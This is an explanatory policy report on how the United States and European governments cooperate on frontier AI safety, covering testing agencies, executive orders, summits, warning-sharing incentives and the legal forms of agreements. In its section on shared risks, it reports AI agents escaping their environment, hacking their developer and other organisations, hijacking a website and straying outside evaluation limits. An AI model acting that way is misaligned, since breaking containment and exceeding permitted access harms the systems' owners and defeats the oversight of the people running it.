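# Cooperation on AI safety between the United States and European states: joint mechanisms, shared interests and points of divergence

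## The governments and agencies involved

The United States and European governments work together to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Their officials test models jointly, share technical findings and incident reports, negotiate over access to restricted models, and coordinate controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Most of this cooperation is voluntary. The relationship is lopsided because American companies build most of the strongest models, while European governments mostly buy, regulate or test what those companies make.

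Cooperation on AI safety is bilateral when the United States deals with a single European state, such as the United Kingdom or Germany, or with the European Union as a body. The EU's institutions write and enforce much of the law on AI for all 27 members, but the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The EU therefore cannot offer the United States what a German or French intelligence service can.

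### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed boundary, and the governments that needed one have drawn it in different places. The EU's AI Act has a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and a model is presumed to belong to it once its training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. The American counterpart, "covered frontier model", comes from the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. It depends on a model's cyber capabilities, measured against a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the American term has no public definition. European officials can work out, at least in principle,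 which models fall into the EU category, but they cannot check for themselves which models the American one covers.

AI safety covers harm from accidents, misuse and loss of human control over a system. Some writers use the term more broadly, and the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* applies it to risks ranging from privacy violations and hiring software that marks down women's résumés to AI-engineered pathogens. Since 2025, the American and British governments have preferred the term "AI security", which emphasizes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and other threats to national security. The two terms overlap heavily, and a test of whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen fits under either. The main topics that AI security leaves out are bias and discrimination, while loss of control is neither clearly included nor clearly excluded.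 The German Marshall Fund advises European officials to offer Washington joint work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy without calling it "AI safety".

### From Bletchley to the return of oversight

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that governments should work on the problem together. The British and US governments each founded an AI Safety Institute to test such models, and in April 2024 they signed a memorandum on joint testing. Other governments then founded their own institutes, and the institutes formed an international network. According to the German Marshall Fund, the United States is still a member, along with eight other countries and the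 EU, and the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The tone changed at the next major summit in Europe, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told leaders that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". About sixty governments and organisations, including France, Germany, China and the EU, signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Their reasons appear to have differed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and dealt too lightly with national security, objections that Vance was unlikely to have made.

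Days later the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the U.S. federal agency that houses the American institute, went further, telling partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. On 3 June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

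The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI tasks that were recognisably the old institute's work, although Lutnick's rhetoric about "censorship and regulations" suggested that the institute would be dismantled. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with priority given to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But it was also told to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the EU's most natural technical partner in Washington has orders to push back against EU rules.

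The US government resumed oversight of AI models in 2026 because of models with cyber capabilities. In April the American developer Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to Claude Mythos, a model that UK AISI's testers found could exploit security weaknesses. The same skill can be used to patch a hospital's network or break into it, so deciding who gets such a model, and when, became a matter of national security. The White House no longer wanted to leave that decision to the companies alone.

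In late May, the White House postponed a nearly identical draft of the June order when it seemed ready to sign, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Lobbyists had also reportedly got the government's testing period cut from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Under the signed order, developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", the companies or agencies that get the model ahead of the public. Participation is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out reading the section as a basis for mandatory licences. Yet ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, a ban that lasted less than three weeks. Chatham House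 calls the approach volatile, and these events support that description.

The voluntary testing framework that the order called for has existed since August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A month later the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A European government that wanted to align its tests with the American ones would have had no public text to work from.

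### Who does what in Washington

CAISI is the technical counterpart of the European institutes. In April 2026, for example, NIST reported CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI cannot stop a release or compel a developer to submit a model. Its stated priorities are more commercial than an outsider might expect from a testing body. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March include the spread of AI through the American economy and an international environment that favours the adoption of American AI.

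The US centre has limited capacity and an unsettled position. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the post within days of his appointment in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. The centre has also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others expect it to gain standing and perhaps money from being closer to the president. The more immediate problem for foreign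 partners is probably that nobody can say who will run the centre in a year.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports, and CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its technical work has continued. The centre has since issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

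The NSA, the American signals-intelligence service, has more say than CAISI on cyber capabilities. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models count as covered frontier models after consulting other officials. CAISI would contribute through NIST, which has only a consulting role in the design of the process. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and rules on whether a model meets it, with no outside check for errors, and proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The arrangement also creates a difficulty for allies, which the Federation does not dwell on. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, so it can discuss them fairly freely with foreign institutes. Classified benchmarks can be shared only through intelligence channels, which are much more open to London than to Berlin or Brussels.

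The Commerce Department controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses the sale of advanced chips abroad. The ban of June 2026 showed that the department will apply the same power to AI models. The State Department negotiates with foreign governments and oversees the agreements that other departments want to make with them.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026, now sits above all of these. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'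 led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Force coordinates but does not regulate. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its members adopted a charter at their first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biosecurity and the control of models, and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches and other incidents to the government. Trump also named the groups that the Force should consult: consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does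 not include foreign governments, and although Clayton may well deal with them through his main job, the announced mandate does not require him to.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the unit pursues foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who try to compromise American AI. It is separate from Clayton's but works with it.

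No federal agency regulates frontier developers as such, but some US states do. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to a state office, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation, and New York has passed a nearly identical law. The German Marshall Fund suggests that European officials also talk to these state offices. That seems sensible for exchanging information, but state offices have no authority over exports or intelligence.

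### Who does what in Europe

UK AISI is the strongest testing body on the European side and, by the budget figures above, much larger than CAISI. It is part of the British technology department and has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These agreements are voluntary, as in the United States, and Britain has no statute specific to frontier models. Because Britain is outside the EU, its government can make agreements with Washington without having to consider EU competences. After the Mythos evaluation, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and added that this did not weaken the relationship with the United States.

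In Germany, several offices share the work, and an American negotiator will usually need to deal with two of them. The Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, created in May 2025, leads on AI policy. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority under the interior ministry, has the technical staff. It examines the security of IT products, including AI systems, and publishes guidance on them, so it is the obvious German partner for CAISI on cyber questions.

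France founded INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, shortly before the Paris summit. It is more a standing arrangement among existing agencies than an agency itself. The economy ministry and the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steer it jointly, and its experts come from the national cybersecurity agency, the computer-science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. INESIA evaluates AI and does research but has no power over developers.

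The EU's AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which gives it legal powers to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. The national institutes have none of these powers. An American company may decline UK AISI's request for access, but it cannot lawfully refuse the AI Office while it sells in the EU. As a result, developers and American officials deal with the AI Office mainly as a regulator and less as a research partner. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps member states coordinate on cyber incidents and software vulnerabilities and prepares certification schemes. It has no authority over AI models, but a warning about a flaw that an AI system had found would naturally pass through it.

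Export control in Europe is mostly national. The EU has a common list of dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses), but national authorities decide on export licences. The United Kingdom runs its own system.

| | Tests frontier models | Regulates their developers | Controls exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI (unclassified tests); NSA (classified cyber benchmarks) | No federal regulator; state laws in California and New York | Commerce Department |
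| United Kingdom | UK AISI | No dedicated regulator | Department for Business and Trade |
| Germany | BSI, for cybersecurity | EU AI Office | Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control |
| France | INESIA | EU AI Office | Economy ministry |
| EU | AI Office | AI Office | Common list; member states grant licences |

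## Shared interests and differing security priorities

American and European officials worry about much the same dangers from frontier models. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting to discuss them with the leaders of eight other countries, the US Treasury Secretary and executives of seven AI companies. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories hold that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and they agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the framework would concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control.

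CAISI's priorities cover most of that list, but the United States did not sign the declaration. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) names six states whose leaders signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Britain and Germany are not among them, though the declaration remains open to new signatories.

### Risks that both sides share

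Cyberattacks are the easiest risk to agree on, because Americans and Europeans run the same software. An attacker who uses a model to find a flaw in a common operating system can exploit it in Frankfurt as easily as in New York. Banks also lend to and pay one another, so an attack that stops one bank from paying also harms the banks it owes. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, pledged to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The assessment therefore covers economic questions as well as security.

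American companies have the models that find such flaws first, while Europeans run power grids, hospitals and payment systems that need the repairs. European engineers also know which of these systems can go offline for an afternoon. For now, these defenders need American permission to use the models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that at the start of July the European Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work, but was still negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos.

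The most concrete evidence of 2026 concerns agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists more cases. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations, and models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot strayed outside the limits of their safety evaluations. The article also links to reports of OpenAI agents hijacking a German website and of unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in UK AISI's cyber tests.

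When an American company's agent breaks into a European system, the company has the agent's logs and can shut the agent down, while the victim knows what happened to the system. They will usually need each other's information to reconstruct the incident. UK AISI also has experience testing such models, and Washington appears to see some value in that experience. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on American labs giving the institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

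Researchers disagree about how alarming these incidents are. In a joint letter, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They also want frontier models initially cut off from outside networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and argues that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, as CNA reports. Governments can cooperate without settling this disagreement, because poor engineering is reason enough for common containment standards, although it is a much weaker reason to slow the technology down.

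The public evidence on biological misuse consists mostly of warnings. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of leading AI companies, cited engineered pandemics when they called for international limits on AI, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. An outbreak on one side of the Atlantic would probably reach the other quickly, so each government benefits from the other's precautions. American developers can see what their users ask and block dangerous requests, and UK AISI can check from outside whether the blocks work. The tests are hard to share because a realistic test of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon contains some knowledge of how to make one.

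The United States and Europe have less equal stakes in preventing the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief could try to remove the safeguards, and the developer could not withdraw access. The evidence for this risk is indirect. If OpenAI's agents could hack OpenAI, an outside attacker with a comparable model might be able to do so too. An American company would lose its most valuable asset, while Europeans would lose no property but could face attacks by people using a copy of a model that the US government had never let European defenders use.

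Europe's main contribution here is hardware. According to the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, the Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make components for them. Controls on those machines limit how many advanced chips an adversary can produce, and therefore how widely it could run a stolen model. The Brussels Times reports that the EU plans seven "AI Gigafactories", very large computing centres, and is mobilising around 30 billion euros for them. If American models run there, their weights will need protection there too, and European operators may come to provide it.

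### Why governments withhold warnings

All this gives governments a reason to warn each other. But the government that sends a warning gives up secrets and commercial advantage, while much of the benefit goes to the recipient. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks that rivals such as the United States and China face when they cooperate on safety research. Cooperation can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve models' performance. It can help the partner catch up, and it can expose secrets, for example in tests for biological or nuclear risks. A partner with bad intentions can also hide a backdoor in jointly built software.

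Allies have little fear of sabotage by one another, but secrets and competitive position still matter. Suppose American testers learn that an unreleased model can break into a type of controller used in German factories and waterworks. If they tell Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, the operators can protect themselves. But the testers may also reveal the model's unannounced capabilities, how a classified benchmark works, and a flaw that an American intelligence service would rather keep for its own use.

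A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Two governments each hold one warning. Receiving a warning is worth 3 points. Sending one loses the sender 2 points in secrets and commercial advantage but gains it 1, because it is safer when its partner's systems are safer. The sender therefore loses 1 point overall.

| | European government shares | European government withholds |
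|---|---|---|
| American government shares | American 2, European 2 | American −1, European 3 |
| American government withholds | American 3, European −1 | American 0, European 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the American and European governments each gain a point by withholding, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and score 0, though each would have scored 2 if both had shared.

Repeated exchanges can change the result. Suppose that after every exchange there is a probability p of another, and that each government shares until the other withholds and then never shares again. Continued sharing is worth 2 + 2p + 2p² + … = 2/(1 − p) points, while withholding brings 3 points once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − p) ≥ 3, or p ≥ 1/3. If sending a warning takes c points from the sender instead of 2, the condition becomes p ≥ (c − 1)/3. This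 means p must be at least two thirds when c is 3, and withholding is always better when c is 4 or more.

A government whose cost of sharing is below 1 does best to share even if it gets nothing in return. Bucknall and colleagues describe a real case roughly like this from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices made both countries safer, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. Officials who share AI warnings can similarly reduce the cost by sending the repair and a list of affected products, but not the model's method of attack.

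Real dealings differ from the table, mostly in ways that make sharing harder. American companies build most frontier models, so the US government will usually be the one with warnings to share. European governments will have to offer something else in return, such as UK AISI's test results, reports of attacks on European infrastructure or controls on chipmaking equipment. Withholding is also hard to detect. A government may learn that its ally knew of a flaw only after an attack, if at all.

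The chance of another exchange also depends on politics. When Washington cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, European governments had reason to think another exchange less likely. The Atlantic Council counts unpredictable American policy among the main barriers to cooperation, and warns that excessive unilateral measures strengthen the European wish to depend less on American suppliers. Regular meetings make another exchange more likely. At the start of July, an EU delegation was in the United States to settle how often and at what level the two sides would hold a technology dialogue. Axios expected the dialogue to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. The Atlantic Council also recommends joint risk assessments and scenario planning. These would reveal fewer secrets than an exchange of live warnings, so governments that do not yet trust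 each other could start with them.

### Where security priorities part

The American administration is far more willing than the EU to treat China openly as a threat. EU member states have no unified position on China, according to the Atlantic Council. An American official may therefore judge a joint safety measure mainly by whether it keeps technology from China, while a European counterpart may also consider how it would affect exports.

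American policy on China is not settled either. The Atlantic Council describes apparent disagreement within the administration and reports that European leaders fear a sudden change in policy as part of a US-Chinese deal. That fear is reasonable, given that senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further talks on AI safety, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A European government that gave up sales to China at Washington's request could later see Washington lift the restriction as part of such a deal.

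The administration also wants the United States to stay ahead of every other country in AI, including its allies. According to Axios, the White House judges partners by how they can help America win the AI race. Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially". The Atlantic Council objects that Washington sees allies primarily as "export destinations" and less as partners with their own interests.

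Many European politicians respond by calling for "digital sovereignty", the ability to run essential digital services without depending on the decisions of a foreign government or company. The June ban strengthened their case. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but he criticised the ban as "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. Two days after the directive, an industry group used the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) to demand an immediate summit on AI sovereignty. The worry extends beyond frontier models. France's domestic intelligence service and several German police forces have used data-analysis software from the American company Palantir, and politicians in both countries have pressed for European replacements.

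Europeans disagree about how much technological sovereignty Europe needs. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister makes a modest case, arguing that a state should know where its computing power comes from, who controls it and what happens if it loses access. She loosely compares this to keeping reserves of essential goods and says it has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. The European Commission is more ambitious. According to The Brussels Times, it estimates that "tech sovereignty" needs at least 500 billion euros of investment, and EU leaders will return to the subject of AI on 5 February 2027.

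Europe can expand its computing power and still cooperate with the United States. Europeans could then test models themselves and would have more to offer in exchange. Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, has proposed that the AI Office use the EU's public AI computing centres to check safeguards without relying on companies' assurances, as Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου* reports.

The conflict is sharper over sales and law. CAISI's focus areas include the adoption of American AI abroad, and an American company loses a customer when a European agency switches from its product to a European one. On law, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios. The EU and several European governments nevertheless joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, in June. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company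 Cohere told Axios that governments were reaching the same conclusion, that they would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

The United States and Europe are less clearly divided over military AI. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the United States has to deal with national governments on those uses. The Pentagon's chief technology officer is responsible for building the US system through which AI companies will report incidents, and some European agencies might hesitate to submit their own reports to it. Some European ministers want international attention to military risks. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta, for example, named autonomous weapons among the emerging risks that need a global understanding, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

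When testers use an AI model to find a software flaw, a government's cyber-defence agency wants to publish the fix, but its military may want to keep the flaw secret for use in an attack. An agreement to exchange warnings would have to take account of who decides in each country whether to disclose a flaw.

### Whether to slow development

AI company leaders have done more than governments to put a slowdown on the agenda. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reports the view that slower global development "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible. Anthropic based its reasoning on internal evidence of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that models can train their successors. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed.

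Trump refused, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and arguing that his own leadership and power to regulate were the only safeguards the country needed against the risks, according to the German Marshall Fund. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The administration describes AI as a race that the United States must win by building, and argues that international rules too often hold Americans back. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports "likeminded nations working together" to encourage AI in line with shared values. But the plan objects that too many international efforts have advocated "burdensome regulations", promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values through vague codes of conduct, or come under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Transformer. At the Paris summit of February 2025, Vance complained of foreign governments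 "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to Katz (2025) in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*. By this reasoning, if China ignored a slowdown, the United States would lose its lead and nobody would be safer.

That is a serious argument, but the administration has accepted delays when it controlled them. Axios reports that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of government concerns. The dispute is therefore partly about who may impose delays.

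The main European initiative is a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders from 20 countries, including Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany, issued it on 21 September 2026 with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, but they do not ask for a slowdown. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

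The Straits Times notes that the statement does not outright suggest slowing down. The statement's contents could still have that effect, because a mandatory test can delay a release, and convening states at a capability threshold has little point unless they might decide to wait.

Neither the United States nor China signed the appeal, backed by 22 states, to keep artificial intelligence "under human control". Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, who started the initiative with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued that guardrails would serve both the United States and China. Stubb preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the United Nations, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take it up. Europe was also divided,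 with Britain, France, Italy and Poland absent at the launch, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought the statement too timid. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that society is losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that a global agreement would take years. He says the EU and the American government could instead enforce existing European law and anti-hacking laws now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would probably be quicker than a treaty, but prosecutions for hacking come after the damage is done, and an administration that resents European rules is unlikely to help enforce them.

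EU ministers discussed the idea of a global agreement in Brussels on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltan Tanach, wanted the EU to initiate one, and his government had already proposed placing external evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that Europe should play an important role in shaping safety frameworks. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, said that Europe needed to catch up in developing advanced models. None of the ministers cited by UA.News, which relayed a Politico report, asked for slower development. A minister who wants Europe to catch up has little reason to ask for this unless only those ahead would have to slow down.

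European officials also do not think they need new rules. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA. So far, European governments and the US government appear to disagree less about the pace of development than about whether testing should be mandatory and whether an international body should have a say.

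### Whether other words would help

The German Marshall Fund advises speaking of catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead of "AI safety". This advice assumes that Americans often object more to the label than to the work, and there is a fair amount of evidence for that. Two memos from the White House budget office require federal agencies to keep human oversight and risk management for "high-impact AI", in language that partly mirrors the Biden administration's. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. Of the nine state bills on developers' transparency that the Fund counted, Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and one had sponsors from both parties.

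Children's safety looks like an especially promising area for cooperation. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempts those that protect children. France and Spain are pursuing an initiative to protect minors, with support from Denmark and Greece, and Papastergiou has warned that children can become emotionally dependent on AI companions, according to Newsit.

The two Paris meetings are a rough test of the advice. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a broad text on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. In November 2026 the French hosts offered a narrower text on the safety and security of frontier models. The US Treasury Secretary took part in that meeting, but the United States still did not sign. The narrower subject may have helped to secure US participation, although the hosts kept the word "safety" in the title. The agent incidents of the summer and the arrival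 of Mythos probably did more to change the American position than Europe's wording did.

New wording would not resolve the existing conflict on some subjects. Both sides want to repair cybersecurity flaws, but they disagree about who should get access to the models that find them. Both want tests for catastrophic risk, but Washington wants them to be voluntary, while Merz and von der Leyen have called for mandatory ones. Their aims are closest on children's safety, but even there new EU duties would fall on American companies, and CAISI has orders to guard against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Privacy seems the weakest of the Fund's suggestions, because European privacy law has long caused friction with American companies.

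European officials would lose little by dropping the phrase "AI safety" when they propose a joint cyber test or an exchange of warnings. Dropping it would not help much with proposals for mandatory testing, because American officials object to the obligation itself.

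## Who may sign an agreement, and what it binds them to

An official who rejects mandatory testing may still agree to compare test methods, so the choice of legal form can decide whether there is an agreement at all. Ministers can issue a joint statement in an afternoon, while a treaty can take more than a year to pass through parliaments. The main legal difference is whether the signatories meant to bind their states. The verbs in the text are a better guide to this than a title such as "agreement" or "memorandum". In their binding treaty of 2025, Britain and Germany wrote that "the Parties shall consult each other". Ministers who do not want to bind their states usually write that "participants" "will" or "intend to" do something.

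### Five forms of agreement

| Form | Who signs | Parliament's role | How it ends | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Leaders or ministers, sometimes without a signature | None | Either side stops acting on it | Political embarrassment |
| Agency memorandum | Agency heads or their ministers | None | Either side leaves, often after notice | The partner can stop cooperating |
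| Agreement between ministries | Ministers or senior officials | Usually none, if it needs no new law | By its own terms, often after notice | A legal claim, but only if the text is binding |
| US executive agreement | The president or an authorised official | A vote only if a statute requires one | By its own terms, often after notice | A claim under international law |
| Treaty | Leaders, ministers or ambassadors, followed by ratification | Approval or a chance to object | By its own terms, often after notice | A claim under international law |

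An agency memorandum is usually no more binding than a joint statement, but it names the people who will do the work. On 25 May 2026, British and Australian ministers signed one for their AI institutes. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will share information on frontier capabilities and research findings, and may exchange staff. The 2024 memorandum between the British and American institutes has the same form. If CAISI stopped answering UK AISI's questions, the British could complain to the Commerce Department but could not sue.

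In Germany, whether an agreement between ministries needs parliament's consent depends on what it covers. Article 59(2) of the constitution, the Basic Law, requires consent for treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern matters of federal legislation, but leaves administrative agreements to the government. The German digital ministry could therefore bind itself to exchange staff with CAISI without a vote in the Bundestag, as long as the exchange needed no new statute.

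The United States, France and Britain all involve their legislatures in treaties, but to different degrees. An American president needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. In France, Article 53 of the constitution requires a statute before the president can ratify certain treaties, including those that commit public money or change existing statutes. The British government has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting during that period, but Parliament does not have to vote.

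Treaties are also hard to change. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 17. Juli 2025* (2026), the bill to approve Germany's treaty with Britain, explains that every amendment must itself be ratified. Either country can still leave by giving notice.

A state that breaks a binding agreement owes its partner reparation, and a serious breach allows the partner to suspend or end the agreement. Reparation can be hard to obtain, because the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. If CAISI withheld a test result it had promised to Germany, German officials would probably protest and hold back results of their own, whether the promise was in a treaty or a memorandum.

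### Executive agreements and the duty to tell Congress

An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that an American president makes without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Under international law it is a treaty like any other, so the United States can class a document as an executive agreement while the United Kingdom classes it as a treaty.

The State Department recognises three sources of authority for such agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026): an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. The department cites statutes most often, but it relied on Article II alone for agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information. The United States would probably need an agreement of that kind with an ally before the NSA could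 share its classified AI benchmarks. Courts have said little about how far the president's own powers extend.

A president would also struggle to promise a foreign government something he cannot order at home. No federal statute requires developers to submit their models for testing, so a binding promise to make testing mandatory in the United States would probably need an act of Congress. Congress has formally stated that the executive should not commit to specific legislative text in an international agreement without congressional authorisation.

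The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 reflects that view. Congress passed it because presidents were making agreements without its knowledge. The current version is in the U.S. Code under the title *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. Every month the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and the two foreign-affairs committees the text of each new international agreement, with an explanation of its legal basis. An agency must consult the Secretary before signing a binding agreement for the United States.

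A 2022 amendment extended the reporting duty to "qualifying non-binding instruments". A non-binding text with a foreign government or organisation qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed. The State Department then supplied the diplomatic notes.

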